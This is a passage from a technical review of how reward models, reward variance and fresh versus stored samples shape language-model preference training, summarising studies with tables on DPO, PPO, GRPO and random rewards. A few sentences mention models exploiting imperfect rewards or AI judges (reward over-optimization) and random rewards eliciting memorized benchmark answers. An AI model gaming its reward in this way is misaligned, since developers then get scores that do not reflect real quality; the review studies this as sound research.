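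In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between reward-model accuracy and training results than the other studies did. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using leave-one-out REINFORCE, and treated another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward.

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward | Correlation between accuracy and result |
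|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Offline DPO | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Picking the best answer | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Picking the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Leave-one-out REINFORCE | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The designs differ too much for exact comparison, but accuracy predicts selection better than it predicts online training. In one extreme case, *R-Align*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, used two judges with comparable benchmark scores to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper reports that the reward rose steadily with both judges, but the average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with one and collapsed with the other.

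### Reward variance

Picking the best answer depends only on how a reward model ranks the candidates. Online training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over outputs drawn from the current policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left(r(x,y)\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left(\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\right)^2\right)$$

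Here r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. In a simple model where each output has its own adjustable logit, a small training step changes that logit in proportion to the output's probability times its reward minus r̄(x). If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, the logits hardly change.

In the running example, the generator produces videos U, V and W with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares training on the true reward with training on two substitutes. The last column shows how fast the true reward rises at the start of training, relative to the first row.

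| Reward used | U | V | W | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Accurate but flat | 1.98 | 1.99 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.00006 | 0.01 |
| Partly wrong | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.96 | 1.25 |

The flat reward may still use the whole range from 0 to 2, for instance by giving 0 to static noise that the generator almost never produces. It ranks every pair correctly, but the generator learns from it a hundred times more slowly. The partly wrong reward works better than even the true one at first, because it moves probability away from U faster. But without a KL penalty, it eventually leads the generator to produce only V, with a true reward of 1 instead of 2.

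Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores, so it ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. All the rewards were on a common scale.

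The perfectly accurate reward with low variance produced a significantly slower rise in true reward than the less accurate ones. After one epoch, the rise correlated with reward variance at 0.83, with accuracy on the policy's own responses at −0.28, and with a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of them built to make accuracy look unhelpful, so the negative correlation does not show that accuracy hurts in general. With longer training, the ranking of the rewards changed, as the learned rewards stopped bringing gains sooner than the true one and some began to do harm.

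Shang and colleagues extend this analysis to individual errors. An error on an output the policy almost never produces has little effect. Scoring a common, mediocre output too low can even help, because training otherwise concentrates on that output and stalls there. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for satisfying either could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints allowed the model to learn both, as long as it sometimes met both by chance.

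Among the offline algorithms, a flat reward weakens RWR unless the developer lowers beta, but it doesn't weaken DPO because DPO uses only the order of the scores. The same reward can therefore work well with one algorithm and poorly with another.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also restores the differences between flat scores, but it enlarges errors in the same way. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon report on training a 106-billion-parameter language model, gives an example from training on web searches. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, its weight after the division is 3.75, whether its score is 1.0 higher than the others or only 0.1 higher. The model trained without the division answered a larger share of held-out questions correctly at every point of comparison.

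### Other starting models and other languages

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model can be best for every starting model. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with each of four public reward models, and the best reward model varied with the starting model. For every starting model, training with the reward model that separated responses most strongly produced the largest gain in that reward model's own score, but the reward model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

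Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's usefulness depended more strongly on the policy and prompts in their PPO runs. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and these often failed to improve the policy, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, even though both models descend from the same pretrained Llama model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained only on the Skywork preference data and PPO used prompts from the Tulu 3 mixture. Other reward-model benchmarks did not predict these drops either.

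The researchers therefore advise developers not to download a successful reward model, but to copy its recipe and train a new one from their own model. This advice assumes that preference data carry over better than the reward models trained on them, and another of their experiments partly supports that. The Skywork data helped reward models most with safety and staying on topic, and the Tulu data helped most with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave a higher average than either alone for every base model they tried. Accuracy in mathematics, however, depended mainly on the base model.

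Transfer between kinds of prompt also depends on how the reward model is used. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics when the reward model picked among finished answers, but only 0.15 when PPO trained on it. Accuracy on safety prompts had a higher correlation with the PPO outcome on mathematics, 0.31. They suggest that the kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, which updates one model on all of them.

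Rewards carry over partly across languages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports tests of reward models trained on English preferences from three Reddit forums and applied to machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Their accuracy ranged from 57% to 68%, on average about 6 points above the base language model's. The gain ranged from zero for Korean science questions to 17 points for simple explanations in Chinese. These accuracies were measured on stored comparisons, and the experiments on starting models give reason to doubt that they predict training results.

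An alternative is to translate the response into English before scoring it. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes both approaches, using DPO's implicit reward with a penalty for length. Translation keeps the text within the English reward's range, but the resulting reward cannot distinguish clumsy phrasing in the original from a clumsy translation.

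### One reward model with different prompts

The Rufus-Air report (September 2026) shows how much the prompts can matter when the reward model stays the same. In the last stage of training, Chang and colleagues used GRPO with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to make responses more helpful, harmless and concise. They considered prompts from three public preference datasets and first scored the stored responses in each. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses was widest in HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points, compared with 5.0 in Arena Human Preference and 4.2 in HH-RLHF.

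The prompts with the widest gap were not the best ones. With HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The report attributes this to the reward model, which could not consistently score responses to such complex requests. Prompts about following instructions or using tools failed for the same reason. The reward model had already shown signs of this weakness on RewardBench 2, where it scored 96% on staying on topic and 94% on safety, but only 50% on precise instructions.

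The full set of HH-RLHF prompts also damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The developers removed examples with missing or degenerate responses, about a third of the set, and used the remaining 75,815 prompts for the final model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard v2, which uses a different model as judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. HH-RLHF had ranked only third of five as preference data in the Tulu 2 experiments, so a dataset's prompts can be more useful than its labels.

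The report describes the failed runs without giving scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. An earlier training stage is a clearer example of feedback improving performance beyond what it measured. In that stage, the model was trained on instruction following with an AI judge that applied a rubric, and its score on IFBench rose from 63.8% to 77.8%. IFBench's constraints were chosen to differ from those in common training sets. The developers saw no serious exploitation of the judge, which they attribute to the model already being good at the task. They put the stages with the most easily exploited rewards toward the end so that the model had less time to exploit them.

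### Over-optimization with a fixed dataset

Offline training limits over-optimization because the reward model doesn't score the strange outputs that PPO may produce. But it also worsens over-optimization, because training adds no new scores to correct errors in the dataset, and each further epoch reinforces them.

Choosing the highest-scoring response also favors responses whose scores are too high. If 16 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be too high by about 1.8 on average. Adding candidates raises the chance of including an excellent response, but also the chance of including one that the reward model scores far too high. Frick and colleagues observed this on coding problems, where many reward models began to pick worse answers as the number of stored answers grew toward 32.

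A conservative reward, also called a pessimistic one, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times a choice appears in the dataset. Suppose one kind of response has an average score of 0.6 over 100 examples and another has 0.8 over four. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, their conservative scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so training favours the first. If both averages were accurate, training has favoured a response that is worse by 0.2.

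Text and images rarely repeat exactly, so counting occurrences does not work for generators. One substitute is to train several reward models from different random starts and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. A developer could then use the average score minus a multiple of the spread, or the lowest score. Razin and colleagues note that researchers proposed combining reward models mainly to prevent exploitation, but that it also lowers the risk of a flat reward. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from their shared training data.

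### Control tasks where the reward hardly mattered

Experiments on simulated control offer evidence against the importance of the reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average in 17 tasks from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark that includes walking robots, mazes and traffic. Performance fell by less than 20% by their measure in 12 of the tasks, and in six it did not fall at all.

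The measure is generous because it takes the better of the two replacements. On one task with a hopping robot, the score was 123 with the true rewards, 130 with the average reward and 29 with zero rewards, which the measure counts as no loss. The algorithm also explains part of the result. Advantage-weighted regression is a close relative of RWR, and with zero rewards all its weights are equal, so it becomes plain imitation, which works well when the data come from an expert.

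The reward mattered most where the data were random or came from many tasks. In the two mazes, where the recorded agent had moved between random destinations, the loss was about 87%. A reward learned from 10 to 15 comparisons recovered 86% to 94% of the true reward's advantage over a random policy, although the comparisons came from the true reward, not people.

Imitation cannot explain all such results. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with zero, random or negated rewards. On several datasets, the agents with these wrong rewards did better than imitation, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward. The explanation is that pessimistic algorithms avoid actions that lead outside the dataset, and the data is biased toward long runs without a fall. Recordings end when the robot falls, so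 an agent can stay inside the dataset for long only by not falling.

The effect disappeared where this bias was absent. In the data for a running robot, all recordings had the same length, and agents trained with wrong rewards at best matched imitation in most cases. Data from a wide mixture of policies also required a good reward, because such data contain many ways to survive, including bad ones. This qualifies the ExORL result that wide-ranging data make specialized algorithms unnecessary, since that study used each task's true rewards. The algorithm also mattered. On the walking robot's data, one popular method failed almost completely with wrong rewards, while two methods that were more strictly pessimistic often did well.

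Generators lack the main source of this bias, because a bad response does not end the recording early. The closest equivalent of a constant reward is SFT on every output. In Furuta and colleagues' experiment, SFT on all the generator's own videos improved human ratings far less than RWR with AI feedback did. A constant reward should do little harm only when the dataset consists mostly of outputs worth imitating.

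### Random rewards in language models

A similar puzzle has appeared in online training of language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards, describes experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the model.

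One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with uninformative rewards leads the model to recall memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the memorization explanation on new calculation problems. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

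Another explanation is the clipping of updates in PPO and GRPO. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but clipping can upset this balance and strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the updates mainly make the model more confident. Others find this effect too small to be the explanation and point to gains on models outside the Qwen family. The disagreement is unresolved because the experiments differ in prompts, answer lengths and learning rates.

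*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) relates the gains to what the starting model can already do. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. They propose that the instruction alone can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

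Random rewards should have less effect offline. If RWR's weights are independent of the outputs, its target is the dataset's distribution, as in SFT. If DPO's labels are random with equal odds and each pair has many of them, the target gap is zero and the best policy is the reference model. With one label per pair, DPO would fit the noise. A developer could therefore train once with shuffled scores or labels to measure how much of an offline gain comes from the reward.

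## Experiments that compare a fixed dataset with fresh samples from the model

Algorithms such as PPO draw new samples from the model during training, which changes the training data. The advantage of online training is evidence that algorithms matter if sampling counts as part of the algorithm, but it supports the claim that data matter more if sampling counts as data collection. Much of the dispute depends on how sampling is classified, because fresh samples often make a larger difference than a new loss does.

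### One procedure with two names

Two recent studies give opposite names to nearly the same procedure. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, sample responses once from a starting model, rank them with a reward model, and run DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt. They call this online DPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call it offline DPO because the responses stay the same throughout training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, class even PPO with a learned reward model as a kind of offline RL, because the reward model is trained on a fixed set of preferences.

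The information that fresh samples add depends on where their scores come from. If a program tests the new answers or a person rates them, the scores add information that the fixed dataset lacks, so both the samples and their scores are new data. A reward model trained only on the fixed dataset adds no new judgements, so any gain comes from the algorithm making better use of the same preferences.

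### The 2024 studies

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained language models with 770 million parameters on four preference datasets, using the IPO loss both offline and online. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters, both to label the fixed datasets and to judge the final models. For online training, a smaller preference model was trained on the labelled dataset and then ranked new pairs of responses, so both versions relied on the same preferences. The models trained online generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and their best results were better than those of the offline models on every dataset.

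One possible reason was that online training sees a wider range of outputs. To test this, the researchers saved all the data from an online run and used them for offline training. They also tried other sources of pairs:

| Data for offline training | Result |
|---|---|
| Saved online data, original order | Same as the online run |
| Saved online data, slightly shuffled | About the same |
| Saved online data, fully shuffled | Little better than the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena |
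| Pairs from the final online model | Only slightly better than the reference model |
| Pairs from the SFT model and an early online model | Similar to the original dataset |

The fully shuffled run uses the same prompts, responses, labels and loss as the online run, but in a different order. In the original order, the model trains on pairs it has just generated. After shuffling, it may have to learn early in training from responses it would almost never write. The poor result with pairs from the final online model fits this explanation, since those responses were much better than the reference model's but far from what that model would write.

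The order of the data mattered less when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the preferred response, and offline training on the shuffled data matched online training. The value of fresh samples therefore depends on the loss, so it is hard to credit the gain to the data or the algorithm alone. Larger models also narrowed the gap between shuffled and ordered data on two of three tasks, but the gap between ordinary offline data and online training closed more slowly.

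Tajwar and colleagues tested when fresh samples help, using tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of a response. How often PPO drew new samples hardly mattered when the best length was close to the reference model's usual length. But when the shortest responses were best and the reference model rarely produced them, more frequent sampling gave faster and better results. The advantage grew when they also skewed the preference data away from the reference model's usual lengths. With Pythia-1.4B and a reward model of human preferences, fresher samples also raised the reward for RWR and REINFORCE.

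Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explained the gap through coverage and the KL penalty. Measuring the penalty requires samples from the current policy, which offline DPO does not draw. In the earlier example where the dataset lacked video W, DPO's loss was the same for the tilted distribution and for a policy that produces W 99% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.32 and 1.54, so a few samples from each would reveal the difference.

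Their method, HyPO, adds this measurement. It runs DPO on the fixed preference pairs and draws fresh samples only to estimate the KL penalty, so the samples need no scores. HyPO beat DPO on summarization and general chat benchmarks, even though the fresh samples added no information about which outputs people prefer.

### Why fresh samples should add nothing

These studies agree that sampling helps, but Swamy and colleagues point out that information theory makes this puzzling. According to the data-processing inequality, a calculation on data cannot produce more information about the world than the data already contain. A reward model's scores for new responses are calculated from the recorded preferences and the network's starting parameters, and offline DPO has access to both. The reward model can therefore lose some of the information in the preferences but cannot add any.

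They also prove that DPO and online RL with a learned reward model give the same policies under ideal conditions: the reward model can express exactly the rewards that policies imply, the policies can fit the data as well as any distribution could, and optimization is perfect. The best-fitting reward is then the implicit reward of the best DPO policy. Online RL finds the policy closest to that reward's optimal distribution, and that policy is the DPO policy. The proof holds regardless of the dataset's coverage. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they allow the two methods to differ in how they model the reward and control the KL divergence.

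Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss and the same settings for every version, and the reward model had the same architecture as the policy apart from its output layer. For the "online" versions, they sampled 25 responses per prompt in a single batch. The scores show how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, averaged over three training runs:

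| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human preferences | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on new samples from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the human preferences, then on new samples from that model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training on one batch of new samples, with no new human judgements, gave results about 6 points better than training on the original preference pairs at both model sizes. The number of training steps was the same. At 1.4 billion parameters, a second pass through the original pairs closed less than half of the gap.

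### Six explanations and the generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues considered six possible reasons for this difference:

| Possible reason | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels add no new preferences | No clear mechanism |
| Online training controls the KL divergence better | The gap remains when both versions use the same penalty | At most part of the reason |
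| More samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the prompts added only 0.5 and 0.4 points | Not supported |
| Reward models gain more from varied data | With a narrow dataset, a further round still added 8.4 points | Not supported |
| Reward models generalize better to new outputs | They ranked outputs better than policies did, but also on familiar data | True, but itself unexplained |
| Judging is easier to learn than producing | The gap nearly vanished on two tasks designed to remove this difference | Supported |

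The last row is the generation-verification gap, introduced earlier. A small example shows where the policy's extra difficulty comes from. Suppose a response has two tokens. Starting with A leads to rewards of 2 or 0, and starting with B always leads to a reward of 1. With beta at 1 and a reference model that treats all four responses equally, the best policy chooses A with probability

$$\frac{e^2+e^0}{(e^2+e^0)+(e^1+e^1)} = 0.61$$

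The reward model has to represent only the four rewards, while the policy depends on sums over continuations. Summaries in the experiment could be 53 tokens long, so there were a huge number of continuations. Swamy and colleagues propose that a network learns a simple reward function from relatively few preferences, and that RL then computes a good policy for it. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same preferences.

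A comparison of model sizes supports the first part of this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well for picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, but a larger policy wrote better summaries.

The researchers then removed the gap in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which left the policy little to plan. After DPO, a further round with new samples raised the score only from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise of nearly 10 points for ordinary summaries at the same model size. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden human summary's wording appears in the model's summary in the same order. Judging a summary then requires knowing the hidden one, and anyone who knew it could copy it. New samples changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass through the old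 data raised it to 0.358.

These results fit the explanation but do not rule out others. A reward model has no access to the hidden summaries, so its rankings were probably inaccurate, and new samples with inaccurate labels would bring little benefit under almost any theory. The offline data for the ROUGE-L test also came from the starting model, which removed one of the usual disadvantages of offline training.

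The experiment with the narrow dataset suggests that the source of the responses matters too. All the responses in that dataset came from the SFT model, and GPT-4o chose the winners. DPO trained on these pairs scored 56.8%, and DPO trained on new samples from the same SFT model scored 58.8%, so the advantage of new samples shrank from about 6 points to 2. But GPT-4o was also the final judge, so the better match between labels and evaluation may explain part of the change.

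### Training code models on stored human submissions

Programming is unusually well suited to fixed datasets because websites store many correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, along with their test results. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a public collection. They used a version of leave-one-out REINFORCE, which is normally an online algorithm. A submission received a reward of 1 if it passed all its tests, −0.1 if it failed them, and −1 if it did not compile. Every group of four submissions included at least one success and one failure.

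Ten passes through the data on a single graphics processor took between 35 minutes and 6.4 hours, because the models did not have to generate or test any code. The table shows the share of simple Python problems in the MBPP benchmark that each model solved on its first attempt:

| Model | Before training | Best result | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% (pass 4) | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% (pass 2) | 0% |
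| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% (pass 1) | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% (pass 5) | 57% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% (pass 4) | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% (pass 1) | 0% |

The gains are large, but some may come from learning the output format. Before training, the smallest Qwen model repeated the question and added unrelated text. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 36.2% for what appears to be the same untrained model on the same benchmark, and offline RL raised this only to 39.4%. The results in the table also overstate the performance a developer could expect on new problems, because the best pass was chosen by its benchmark score.

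Five of the six models lost most or all of their best performance with further training. At a very low learning rate, the smallest model neither collapsed nor improved. Anand and colleagues link collapse to growing variance in the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the stored code. The variance stayed below 0.12 at the lowest learning rates and exceeded 3,000 in two runs that ended at 0%.

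Their loss helps explain this. A failed submission has a negative weight, so the loss keeps falling as the submission's probability approaches zero. In online training, the model soon stops producing such a submission, so it drops out of the updates, but with a fixed dataset the model trains on it again in every pass. DPO reduces the weight of a pair as the gap between its two outputs widens, but this loss has no such correction and no KL penalty.

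Replacing the stored submissions with other human submissions to the same problems raised the smallest model's score from 42% to 46%. When training on the new submissions began, the model again gave their tokens probabilities close to those of its own preferred tokens. Fresh data therefore doesn't have to come from the model. The gain is uncertain, though, because the 42% came from a repeat of the run that had reached 48%.

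Wu and colleagues compared several losses on CodeNet and found that the best one depended on the model and the difficulty of the problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, SFT left accuracy almost unchanged at 1.4%, while offline RL raised it to 2.7%. On introductory problems, SFT reached 9.2% and offline RL 7.7%. When the loss included negative weights, the half-billion-parameter model barely improved on introductory problems, reaching 0.07%. Its accuracy rose to 1.67% when the researchers made all the weights positive, as in RWR. Neither CodeNet study trained the same models online, so they do not show how much fresh samples would have added.

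### Regenerating the dataset between rounds

Developers can also take a middle course and renew the samples only occasionally. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. Rewards came from an answer checker for mathematics and a public reward model for chat. The chat evaluations used two versions of GPT-4 as judges.

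| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
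| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating every 100 steps recovered at least 90% of the advantage of fully online DPO over offline DPO. In chat, updating every 10 steps recovered 95% of it on AlpacaEval 2 but only 39% on Arena-Hard, where updating every 5 steps recovered 95%. Fresh samples mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses, since the difference between offline and online DPO was three to eight times as large as the difference between online DPO and GRPO.

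The generation-verification gap does not explain this advantage, at least not in the form that Swamy and colleagues tested. Offline DPO here already learned from the checker's or reward model's judgements of the starting model's responses. Online training added judgements of responses from later versions of the model, which count as new data by the test of where the scores come from.

The chat result may overstate the benefit of fresh samples. Training used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. Offline training reused the same pairs on each pass, while online training generated new ones, so a larger fixed dataset might have narrowed the gap. The mathematics experiment drew on more than 250,000 problems, so repetition is less likely to explain the gap there.

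Fresh samples also did not compensate for an unsuitable task and reward. When the researchers ran online DPO on chat prompts instead of mathematics problems, the model scored 35.0 on MATH-500, compared with 58.7. This 23.7-point difference is nearly five times the gain from switching from offline to online DPO on mathematics. However, chat and mathematics differ much more than two datasets for the same task would.

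Other experiments support the middle position, with some limits. A single new batch produced a clear gain in the summarization experiment, and Tang and colleagues found that slight shuffling did no harm. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model also improved greatly over three rounds of DPO, although the later rounds used new prompts. Image and video generators, by contrast, gained little from DPO after the first round. In the chat experiment, updating every 100 steps was unstable, and updating every 10 steps meant up to 150 updates, far more than the two or three rounds developers usually have in mind. Regeneration therefore recovers much of the online advantage in language models, but how often it is needed depends on the task.

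### When online training follows offline training

Many developers use a fixed dataset only to prepare a model for online RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the loss with the best offline score is not reliably the best preparation. They trained models on correct solutions to logic puzzles with many versions of the SFT loss, then trained them all identically with GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a loss that uses only tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability gave the best score before GRPO and the worst score after it.

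They attribute this to the solutions having been written by another model, whose reasoning sometimes follows paths that the trained model would rarely take. Imitating the start of such a path helps little in online RL, where the model must complete it alone. Their method, PEAR, therefore weights each token by how likely the trained model is to write the rest of the solution, relative to the model that wrote it. If two tokens remain, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 under the trained model and 0.9 and 0.8 under the other, the weight is 0.06/0.72, or one twelfth. In practice, PEAR limits the ratios to keep the weights from becoming so extreme.

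Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to GRPO on a different collection of puzzles:

| Model | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

For the two larger models, adding the offline data raised the final score by about 40 points, and changing the loss added another 8 to 10. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the data added 10 points and changing the loss added 25. PEAR did not always beat SFT before online training, so a comparison that stopped after the offline stage could have missed its advantage. These experiments compared versions of SFT and did not test how DPO or other preference losses rank after further online training.
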